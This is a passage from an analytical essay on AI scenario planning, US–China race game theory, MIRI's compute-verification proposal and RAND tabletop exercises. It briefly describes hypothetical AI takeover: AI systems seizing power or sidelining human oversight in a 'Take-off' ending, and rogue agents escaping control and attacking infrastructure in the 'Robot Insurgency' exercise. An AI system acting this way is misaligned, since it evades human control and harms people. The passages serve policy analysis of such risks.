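- *Exponential growth, with verified restraint:* Each government controls an ASI, and each posts a permanent team at the other's nuclear command to confirm that humans still make the launch decisions.

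In the second one, ASI exists despite the restraint. Whether that is a contradiction depends on what the two countries agreed to limit. If "verified restraint" meant a successful ban on developing AGI and ASI, planners would have to remove the 12 combinations in which such systems exist, leaving 48. If it could also mean limits on how governments use AI, all 60 would remain. Anyone adding the variable would have to specify which limits it covers, which would be useful in itself because "international cooperation" in the Ottawa recommendations covers both kinds.

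The ASI combination would also be useful alongside "Hypercompetition". The technology and the two owners are the same, so officials who worked through both stories could ask how much of the danger comes from the ASIs and how much from the lack of an agreement.

A larger grid would not have guaranteed a cooperative scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five of 30 combinations, and they could have kept the same five from a grid of 60. But they would have passed over 30 combinations that included an agreement, and they would probably have felt obliged to explain why.

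### How the Centre for Future Generations made room

The Centre describes its five scenarios using two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. These allow only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share a combination and differ in some other respect. The Centre says that a larger framework with more factors lies behind the scenarios. The two published variables help readers navigate the set, but other factors also shaped the scenarios.

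In its account of the method the Centre, or CFG for short, describes a blend of techniques that includes morphological analysis and expert groups inspired by the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Morphological analysis is a way of handling more factors than fit on two axes. It works roughly like this:

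1. The analysts list the factors that matter and give each a few possible values.
2. They compare the values two at a time and mark the pairs that could not occur together.
3. They discard every combination that contains a marked pair.
4. They group the remaining combinations and write stories for the groups that seem most useful.

The second step saves analysts from having to assess every combination of values separately. Suppose there are five factors: the speed of progress, the number of leading developers, how freely companies publish their models, how easily outsiders can detect large training runs, and relations between the United States and China. With three values each, they produce 3⁵, or 243, combinations. But there are only ten pairs of factors, with nine pairs of values in each, so the analysts have 90 comparisons to make. If they decide that undetectable training runs rule out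 verified limits on training, that single decision removes 27 combinations. A truce that nobody can verify would still pass the check, as it does in the Centre's "Multipolar world".

None of this helps if relations between rivals are not among the parameters. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, illustrates the method with Norwegian defence planning, which aimed for a scenario set covering all external security challenges to Norway. He defines four parameters and uses them to sort the whole range of possible futures into non-overlapping classes. But a treaty that works is not a security challenge, so even a set built this thoroughly could be complete by this standard and contain no working treaties. In that case, the analysts would have excluded them when they defined the question, before choosing any parameters.

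Johansen's distinction between a class of futures and a single scenario also applies to RAND's grid. The cell for a halt among several developers is a class that could include a treaty both powers keep, a treaty only China breaks, or a halt the two governments reach without a treaty. "The Corked Bottle" is one example, and readers who see only that one may well assume the others would turn out the same way.

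The Centre partly avoids this problem by giving every scenario two endings. "Plateau", for instance, is about slow technical progress, and its ending depends on whether one huge training run succeeds. If the run fails, investors lose interest and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If it succeeds, the story leads to the matching American, European and Chinese laws of "Decentralised mayhem". Rivals therefore coordinate in one of the two endings, although neither the scenario's title nor its place on the chart suggests cooperation.

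"Take-off" is an even less likely place for it, since a planner would expect only a race in that part of the chart, but one of its two endings includes restraint. American and Chinese companies race to superintelligence, and in one ending the AI systems seize power. In the other, AI systems coordinate policy across countries until something like a world government begins to emerge, and by 2032 humanity has chosen to slow progress while it decides what kind of future it wants. It is unclear how much of this mutual pause is humanity's own choice, since by then people have mostly stopped overruling the AI systems.

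The two endings also leave open whether a US–China agreement can last. In "Diplomacy", the agreement grows into a treaty in one ending and decays in the other. RAND had to choose one outcome because it wrote only one story per cell.

One drawback of this approach is that ten endings take a long time to read, and officials with an afternoon to spare might read only two. The Centre also says that it does not present its approach as a universally replicable method. Another team could start with the same factors, follow the same steps and never arrive at "Diplomacy". The scenario exists at least partly because these particular authors thought it worth writing, which weakens the claim that structure determines content.

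### Choices that come before the axes

Some sets rule out most forms of cooperation with their opening premise. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and they discuss their scenarios under the heading "Post-AGI Geopolitical Worlds". That is a legitimate subject, but an agreement that prevents AGI can only be an exception in a study of the world after AGI, so they call the two in which development halts "off-ramp scenarios". The premise leaves room for a joint project or shared standards, so it cannot explain their absence.

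Taking a single country's point of view can also keep cooperation out. RAND's interviewers asked what would happen if American companies led AI development while their government struggled to influence it, and what would happen if the US government took over. They had no question about an agreement between Washington and Beijing, though they invited interviewees to suggest other scenarios. In Ottawa, participants were less alarmed by an American ASI than by a Chinese one, partly because the United States was "an ally country to Canada". When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that the pragmatic course was to hope to be on the Americans' good side.

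GO-Science advises planners to think about who their work will affect and how to represent those people's perspectives. For either set, that might have meant inviting someone from India or Brazil. A country with no frontier developer has more reason to care whether the two powers can agree on anything than which of them wins.

Diplomacy takes years however capable the AI is, so the period a scenario set covers also affects whether it can include an agreement. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say in a footnote that setting their scenarios in 2027 or 2035 instead of 2030 would simply make each level of AI capability more or less likely. That is right about capabilities but wrong about diplomacy. American and Soviet negotiators started talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, broke them off in 1983, resumed them in 1985 and signed a treaty in 1987. A scenario set covering 2026 to 2030 would end before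 a similar process finished, while one that ran to 2035 could include the signing and the first accusations of cheating.

A scenario's starting point also affects how much room it leaves for cooperation. Each of the Ottawa narratives opens in 2030, and in three of them ASI already exists, so it is too late to prevent it. RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" opens with China's leaders already feeling cornered. An opening crisis does not always rule out an agreement. In "The Corked Bottle" and "Diplomacy", an accident prompts one. An accident may make agreement easier than a confrontation does because it frightens both governments without making them fear each other.

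Experts can also discard a future before plotting it on a chart. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP 2023) describes how its specialists met monthly to develop four futures for 2030. Their editor notes that expert analysts habitually check whether ideas are credible, sometimes without realising it, and that the team tried to keep uncomfortable developments instead of "prematurely omitting" those that seemed implausible. This is good advice, but people who work on defence may find it easier to follow for wars than for treaties, because suggesting an unlikely treaty can make them look naive, whereas considering an unlikely war seems prudent.

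Finally, an agreement can be left out because it belongs partly to each of two kinds of scenario. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, has separate sections on contextual scenarios and policy scenarios. Broadly, contextual scenarios vary conditions that the planner cannot control, and policy scenarios vary what the government does. A US–China agreement depends on both. Someone writing contextual scenarios may leave it out because it is policy, and it will then be missing from the whole set if nobody writes the policy scenarios.

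### The case for few axes

Planners have a strong practical reason to resist extra axes, because every yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Three more would have raised the Ottawa count from 30 to 240, and the work had to be done in one day. Officials get more use from a set they can remember than from a complete one they never finish reading, so anyone who wants to add cooperation should be prepared to say what they would remove.

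Another defence is that planners should choose axes that policy can influence, which was one of RAND's reasons for choosing centralisation. The test is sensible, but an agreement between governments meets it equally well. This argument supports having few axes, but it doesn't show that these were the right ones.

The technical objection is better. Good axes are reasonably independent of one another, and an agreement to limit AI would not be independent of how fast AI advances or how many developers there are. Crossing it with those axes would produce contradictory combinations, like the 12 that a ban on AGI and ASI would eliminate from the Ottawa grid. But RAND's axes are not independent either. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that centralisation affects who gains power and that geopolitical decisions affect centralisation. They kept both axes and discussed the interaction scenario by scenario,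 which worked well enough and would also work for cooperation.

One could also reply that no single set has to cover everything. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares several ways of exploring AI futures, concludes that none can reliably predict them, and calls for a more balanced portfolio of methods. On this view, RAND can map the balance of power and leave treaties to others. This division works for researchers, who read many of these documents, but an official who attends one workshop a year will probably rehearse only one set and won't rehearse what it leaves out before the next year.

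A scenario set can represent cooperation without a new axis by giving one of its existing stories a second ending. In RAND's "Cold War 2", the United States and China build roughly equal AGI systems and barely coordinate on safety. Suppose a Chinese system disables part of a power grid. In one ending, Beijing conceals the cause, and an American system with the same flaw fails three weeks later. In the other, the two countries have agreed to share accident reports, and American engineers have the data by the next morning. The balance of power is the same in both endings, so both fit in the scenario's existing cell.

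## Whether a rival could exploit an agreement

A government that cheats on an AI agreement improves its chance of developing AGI first, but it also makes a disaster more likely, both for itself and for its rival. Whether it gains from cheating depends on which effect is larger. The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares the two in a model small enough to work through by hand.

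Cheating on an agreement benefits the cheater in some versions of the model but not in others. Whether it does depends largely on how soon the other side would notice. Scenario writers often leave that timing vague.

### A race between two countries

Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between baseline development and accelerated development, which is faster because it puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B* from using its rival's AGI. The difference between *A* and *B* is the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from developing AGI first.

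If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both incur a penalty *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse of AI, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | Each gets ½*A* + ½*B* | US gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*; China gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
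| **US: accelerated** | US gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*; China gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | Each gets ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* |

If China accelerates, the United States incurs *c* whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too. If China holds back, the United States gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating. This "racing gain" is its extra chance of being first multiplied by the first-mover advantage. But by accelerating it also incurs *c*.

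When the racing gain is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the gain is smaller than *c*, the game is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate. In either equilibrium, neither country can do better by changing course alone.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The racing gain is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The two columns below differ only in the cost of acceleration.

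| What the countries do | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 44 for that country, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

With the lower cost, a country that expects its rival to hold back can raise its payoff from 60 to 74 by accelerating. Both countries reason this way, so each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it would have had if both had held back. With the higher cost, accelerating alone reduces a country's payoff from 60 to 44, so an agreement to hold back can last.

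Only the first agreement lets a country gain by cheating while the other complies. The second is still risky to sign, because a country that complies while its rival accelerates ends up with −4. If the United States puts the probability that China will hold back at *q*, the matrix implies that baseline is the better choice when *q* is greater than the racing gain divided by *c*, which here is 24/40, or 60%. Imperfect inspections could be enough if they made each government more than 60% confident that the other would hold back. If *c* were 10, accelerating would be the better choice even for a government that was certain of the other's restraint.

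These results assume that both governments see the same dangers. If the United States puts the cost at 40 and China puts it at 10, China will accelerate regardless of what the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, will too. A government that thinks the danger is small can therefore spoil an agreement that the other would have kept. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model, and they argue that coordination will require common knowledge of the risks.

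### The missing option of a halt

"Baseline" means a slower race, not a halt. Exactly one country always develops AGI in the model, so if two countries both hold back, each still has an even chance of finishing second. They cannot agree to stop for good or build AGI together. The model therefore cannot show whether a treaty like MIRI's would hold, or whether a "CERN for AI" would be better than a race.

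A joint project would be easy to add. In the example above, it might give each country a guaranteed 60 instead of an even chance of 100 or 20. The average is the same, but a cautious government would prefer the guarantee.

A halt is harder to assess, because the result depends on the value assigned to a world without AGI. If that value is zero, neither country in the example would sign, since even the worst outcome for both, 20 each after both accelerate at the higher cost, is better than a halt. If it is 30, both would prefer a halt to that outcome. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work could allow for AGI never arriving.

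*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does include a pause. If neither side builds ASI, each gets zero. A side that builds ASI and aligns it gains *W*. If alignment fails, everyone loses *D*. Building alone is better than a mutual pause only when the chance of disaster is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times *W*, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the race has the same two equilibria as the coordination game, and neither side gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping.

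The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although fear of losing is the usual reason people give for racing. How bad losing would be does affect how confident a government must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a government should pause when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71% confident. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory therefore has a good reason to insist on stricter inspections, but the dread by itself is no reason to reject a treaty.

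The post is less persuasive about what leaders believe. Much of its evidence that decision-makers take disaster seriously comes from the heads of AI companies, who would not be the ones signing a treaty. One reader also objected that the prize can be personal, since a leader might hope ASI would arrive in time to save them from ageing and death. The author replied that government leaders are not considering this. If some are, their *W* could be very large.

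### What happens when governments can respond

Governments can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. Repetition can make cooperation easier because the other player may punish cheating in a later round. But it does not help if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat then, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

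AGI adds a complication because its arrival, which has a fixed probability in each round of the model, ends the game. Until then, the countries collect interim returns, which are the benefits of ordinary AI progress.

Suppose the two countries agree that each will hold back until the other accelerates, after which both will accelerate for good. If the interim returns are the same whatever either country does, this agreement can last when *c* is greater than the racing gain multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the round when someone cheats. In the first example, where restraint was impossible in the single-round game, *c* is 10 and the racing gain is 24, so the agreement can last as long as that chance is below about 42%. At 10% per round, a country that cheats can expect to gain 2.4 and lose 10.

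A round can be thought of as the time one side needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that AGI will arrive. If inspectors find a breach within two months, the chance that AGI arrives first is about 10%, and the agreement holds. If they need a year, the chance is about 46%, and cheating is worth the risk. If the monthly chance rises to 30% as the technology improves, even two months is too long. An agreement could therefore work for years and fail just before AGI, even if the two governments trust each other as much as before.

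Small commercial profits earned before AGI arrives can also weaken an agreement that fear of disaster would otherwise sustain. In the second example, accelerating alone leaves a country 16 worse off. Suppose it also brings in an extra 2 each round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the country can expect nine rounds of these profits, for a total of 18, which outweighs the loss of 16. A threat of punishment that would cut off the extra profit after one round removes this incentive, but only if the other side would notice the acceleration.

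In the model, AGI has the same chance of arriving in each round whatever the countries do, so accelerating affects who gets it first but not when. An agreement therefore makes AGI safer without delaying it. This is an important limitation for anyone considering a pause, because MIRI and the AI Futures Project want an agreement mainly for the delay.

Root begins with a bleaker game, in which the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play therefore harms restraint in Root's model, although it helps restraint in the other RAND model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because countries in the other model can only change speed, while those in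 Root's can attack each other.

Root finds possible grounds for cooperation on nonproliferation, but only in the last version, where the shared risks accumulate. This is roughly equivalent to having *c* in the simpler model start at 10 and grow by 5 each round. After three rounds it is 25, just above the racing gain of 24, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. This is encouraging, but it means the danger has to build up before cooperation makes sense. The cooperation also concerns keeping AGI away from others, the part of the treaty in "The Corked Bottle" that works fairly well even though both signatories cheat.

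Another RAND essay, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience helps because a country that can withstand a rival's AGI has less to lose by coming second. In the model, this would narrow the gap between *A* and *B* and so reduce the racing gain, even if inspectors found nothing.

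### What MIRI's inspectors could see

A country can punish only the cheating it detects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, describes in detail how detection could work. Under its draft text, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. The rules for training AI would depend on how many computing operations a developer uses.

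| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | The developer needs no approval. |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer needs approval, accepts monitoring and uses only techniques on an approved list. |
| More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may do it. |

The ban starts far below the amount of computing that went into GPT-4, so companies could keep running existing models but could not train stronger ones. To check that nobody was breaking the rules, the coalition would do four things:

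1. Find existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers.
2. Track new chips from the factories, which is feasible because only a few companies can make them.
3. Require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Check what the chips are doing. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, so that they could tell whether a data centre was running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of these visits.

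The 16-chip limit makes it hard for an owner to hide a forbidden training run on unmonitored equipment, because 16 H100s at full speed would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. They would need only about a week to reach 10²², however, so someone could carry out medium-sized training runs without approval and might use them to test better algorithms.

Better algorithms are a serious problem for the agreement. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would no longer need approval. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence work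 and whistleblowers. That seems more manageable than finding every small computer, though Chinese officials would have to trust interviews with American researchers and vice versa.

MIRI acknowledges several developments this system could miss. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut computing needs by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress, and another advance of that size might come with little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI with far fewer chips, in which case chip tracking would offer no protection. MIRI thinks that large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they realize how ASI would affect their power. It believes the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and that delay would weaken it.

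The agreement lets countries keep their chips, so a country could also announce its withdrawal and quickly start a large training run, perhaps before others could stop it. If the chips and chip factories were scrapped, starting such a run would take a decade or more. MIRI did not propose scrapping them, because it wanted to preserve the benefits of existing AI and thought a more permissive agreement would be politically easier.

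The draft's decision rules could also help a country hide a breach. The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council that approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where one party suspects a breach. The council needs consensus for any proactive decision. Taken on its own, this article would let either country block an inspection of its own site. The draft partly compensates by protecting each country's freedom to gather its own intelligence, and a refusal would be informative. But the government that asked for the inspection would still have a suspicion and no proof, much like the governments in "The Corked Bottle".

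### The odds of a successful covert project

The AI Futures Project has estimated the odds of successful cheating under Plan A. In one branch, China attempts a covert AGI project. To win, the project must stay hidden and advance fast enough to matter. The group puts the chance of both at less than 10% "in this particular scenario" and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

A covert project must both stay hidden and move fast enough, so its success can be unlikely even if neither condition is very unlikely. If a project had a 40% chance of staying hidden and, in that case, a 20% chance of moving fast enough, it would succeed 8% of the time. Inspectors reduce the chance of staying hidden. Speed depends mainly on computing power, and in the scenario the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029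 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the computing power that open research has. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues similarly that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments can declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

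A covert project could narrow this gap by copying the algorithms that Plan A requires companies to reveal. To limit this, the plan has developers improve their systems mainly by adding computing power, which a covert project cannot copy. The 10% estimate therefore depends on developers sticking to a less efficient kind of progress even though they compete with one another.

The 10% estimate also depends on the open projects continuing to advance, so it does not apply to a complete halt. Under Plan A, a covert project that moves at a tenth of their speed falls further behind each year. Under MIRI's halt, the open projects stop, so the same covert project would take the lead if it stayed hidden long enough. A halt therefore needs better detection than Plan A does, or at least detection that keeps working for longer.

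A low chance of success also does not make cheating a bad choice by itself. In the earlier example, AGI is worth 100 to the winner and mutual restraint is worth 60. A government with a 10% chance of winning might try a covert project if failure would still leave it with more than about 56, which is about 4 less than restraint would give it. The penalty matters as much as the odds, and imposing a penalty is one purpose of Plan A's arrangement for destroying data centres if the agreement collapses.

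A reader of the group's blog made a related objection, that China might sign the agreement and run a covert project because slowing the United States is "a goal in itself". The reader thought China would benefit whether or not the project succeeded, and that this branch was therefore much more likely than 10%. But the group's 10% is the chance that a covert project succeeds, not the chance that China tries one.

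The objection is still a good one. China would get the American slowdown just by signing, so cheating would not add to that benefit. But a government that signed only for the slowdown would have less to lose if the agreement collapsed. If it were caught cheating after three years, the agreement would end, but it would already have benefited from three years of American restraint. It could therefore see a covert project as a further gain at little risk. Whether this is realistic depends on what the Chinese government wants. If it also fears losing control of AI, as the scenario assumes, it would have much more to lose from the agreement's collapse.

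A comment in the same discussion puts the bargain in terms that an American official might accept. The United States would give up some of its lead in exchange for several years of alignment research for the world, "knowing China will cheat at the margins and eventually leave". The official would have to judge whether the research was worth the lost lead and some exploitation, but would not first have to decide that China was trustworthy.

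### Arms control, a cartel or a faster race

Critics of AI treaties also have an argument that does not depend on China's motives. Contributors to the Perry World House collection of September 2025 broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain why by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear programmes are specialised and need facilities that outsiders can recognise, whereas military and civilian AI are closely connected and often work in the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets, a problem that Vaynman and Volpe call an arms-control "dead zone".

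MIRI's thresholds avoid part of this problem. They apply to every large training run, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was civilian or military. But the inspectors would need access to nearly every large data centre in both countries, including those that serve the armed forces. A government might refuse access for reasons unrelated to cheating, and its rival would find it hard to tell whether it was cheating.

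Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and set standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Military systems might carry watermarks that others can verify, or run on separate hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments would pay more for compliant products and help with the cost, and companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

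These are good incentives for a company that wants customers, but a secret government project has no customers to lose, so the cartel would do little to deter one. It would also have little effect on the race to AGI, since two members could follow every standard while training stronger systems as fast as possible. A cartel would help more with a smaller danger, that one country mistakes its rival's civilian AI for a weapon and panics or attacks.

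Sarah Kreps questions whether slowing down is safer at all. She thinks the most dangerous period may be just before AGI, when neither power knows what the other has or intends. Prolonging that period would leave more time for a miscalculation. A faster and more open race could give both sides a clearer idea of what to expect, and AGI might then help governments make better predictions. This challenges the assumption that acceleration is harmful. Abraham and colleagues consider the possibility that *c*, which represents that harm, is negative, so that everyone gains from acceleration, but they call it implausible. Kreps gives a reason to think that at least one part of *c*, the risk of conflict between great powers, could shrink as development speeds up.

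Her argument works best against a badly monitored treaty such as "The Corked Bottle," which slows AGI development and leaves both countries guessing for longer. Working inspections would reduce the guessing without speeding up development. The combination she hopes for is also hard to achieve, because a country that is racing has good reason to hide its progress. Miles Brundage, who takes the opposite side in the same collection, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. The editors think the disagreement may depend on whether he is right about this and whether competition makes openness less likely.

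James Fearon argues in his chapter that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. If so, the country that comes second can still protect itself from invasion, which makes the prize for coming first smaller. In the first numerical example, cutting *A* from 100 to 50 reduces the gain from racing from 24 to 9. This is below the cost of 10, so restraint becomes stable even in a single-round game.

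Governments act on what they believe, though, and Karl Mueller warns in his chapter that mistaken beliefs about AGI can be as dangerous as the technology. An American president who expected AGI to defeat China's nuclear deterrent would expect a gain of 24 from racing, even if Fearon were right. Explaining the limits of AGI to both governments might therefore protect an agreement more than sending extra inspectors would.

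### What would justify calling an agreement "exploitable"

Inspectors will miss some things under any agreement, so the possibility of secret cheating does not by itself show that a rival could exploit one. A breach of the 2024 US–China agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, for example, would be very hard to detect, but a government might gain little by secretly handing launch decisions to an AI.

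To show that a country could exploit an agreement on training, an analyst would need to estimate how many chips it could hide, what it could build with them, how long the project could run before somebody noticed, and whether it could reach AGI or some useful military system in that time. A few thousand hidden H100s might be plenty under MIRI's thresholds, while 500,000 might not be enough under Plan A.

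The incentive to cheat also depends on what a country would gain compared with signing and complying. That gain excludes its rival's slowdown, which compliance also brings, but includes whatever the cheat keeps after discovery. If it can keep a powerful model when the agreement collapses, cheating might be worthwhile even if its project has poor odds of winning the race. Cheating looks much worse if the other side can respond by destroying data centres or quickly restarting its own programme.

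Before signing an agreement, governments could measure, rather than guess, how quickly they would find hidden chips. In a paper exercise, one team could hide a known number of chips and another could search for them using realistic sales records, electricity bills and satellite images. The case for an agreement would be much stronger if the searchers usually took two months than if they took two years. Allies could run the same test with real chips in a few of their own data centres. The results would not reveal China's intentions.

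Such a test would be especially useful for "The Corked Bottle", in which governments look for scientific breakthroughs and sudden economic growth as signs of cheating. These signs would probably appear only after a covert project had begun to succeed. Missing chips and unexplained electricity use could appear earlier, while the other side still had time to respond.

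## What players choose in crisis exercises

A search for hidden chips would show how quickly one government could catch another cheating, but not whether either would want an agreement. Tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers in a facilitated discussion of a scripted crisis, offer some evidence about that. RAND's "The Corked Bottle" specifies that both governments cheat. In an exercise, a player would have to choose to cheat, perhaps after another player had argued against it.

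The results so far depend heavily on what the designers ask players to do. When players advise an American president, some recommend an understanding with China, and every group wanted China's help when the enemy was a rogue AI. Teams competing to build advanced AI usually race, even when some players work on AI risks in real life.

### Two Moonshots

Each exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series imitates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour meeting in which 10 to 16 players, with no preparation, deal with a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players, who discuss courses of action proposed by their fictional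 staffs and advise the president on how to respond. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one such crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its system has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, writes that the series draws on policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, and that even experienced policymakers struggled with this scenario.

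To speed up American AI, players often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They could also recommend measures to hold back China's programme. Some players preferred an entente with China, an understanding between governments that falls short of an alliance.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate their own country's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an entente. Players who thought AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures.

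An entente was therefore a serious option for some American players even after they had learned of a Chinese sprint to AGI. But if recommendations follow so closely from fears, the choice of players may decide the result. If eight of 12 players fear China most and four fear AI most, the group will probably advise acceleration. Replacing four of the eight with people who fear AI most could change the advice, even though China's actions are the same. Predd and colleagues describe the two camps in their summary but do not give the size of either.

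An entente also requires a second government, but every player takes the role of an American official. The players can recommend talks but cannot find out whether Beijing would agree to them, or what it would want in return.

The players also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims, including whether China could really reach AGI in 12 months and whether the American company already had. Analysts who could answer those questions would also be useful for verifying any later agreement.

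### When the enemy is a rogue AI

The "Robot Insurgency" scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate with the players, so the players have to guess what the agents want.

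In the first turn of all four runs, which began in spring 2025, players argued about who the culprit was because their policy towards China depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response towards China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
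| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close collaboration. They also said the possibility of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. A government that blamed China in the first week could therefore lose Chinese cooperation that it needed a week later. To avoid this, players wanted better ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

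Once players knew that the attacker was a rogue AI, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing for this danger in advance, so that both sides would already be familiar with the problem. Trump and Xi discussed a similar channel on AI about a year later. But players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

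The choice of players matters less to this finding than it does in "Two Moonshots", because the four groups were quite different. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players were current or former American government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts and all 11 in the fourth came from government, yet both groups wanted China's help.

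However, they were cooperating against a common threat after the damage had begun. Sharing information about a rogue AI requires the United States to give up much less than accepting inspectors or a limit on its own systems would, so an official could support the back channel and still reject every treaty described so far.

Later exercises have covered other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 players in total, about a pandemic that followed the accidental release of a virus AI had helped to design. In the scenario, several states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, and also proposed better monitoring of proliferation and more intelligence work. A country could do all of this alone, but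 monitoring proliferation would also help to enforce an agreement against such weapons.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members. These governments, like Canada's, don't control whether the US and China reach an agreement, so an exercise could begin with one already in force.

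Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The reports on "Two Moonshots", "Robot Insurgency" and "Viral Uplift" cover 20 of these runs. Researchers could learn a good deal from the rest about when Americans favour cooperation, provided the notetakers recorded it consistently.

### Races and broken promises in Intelligence Rising

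Researchers in Britain and the United States developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which one team typically plays the American government, another the Chinese government, and two more play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

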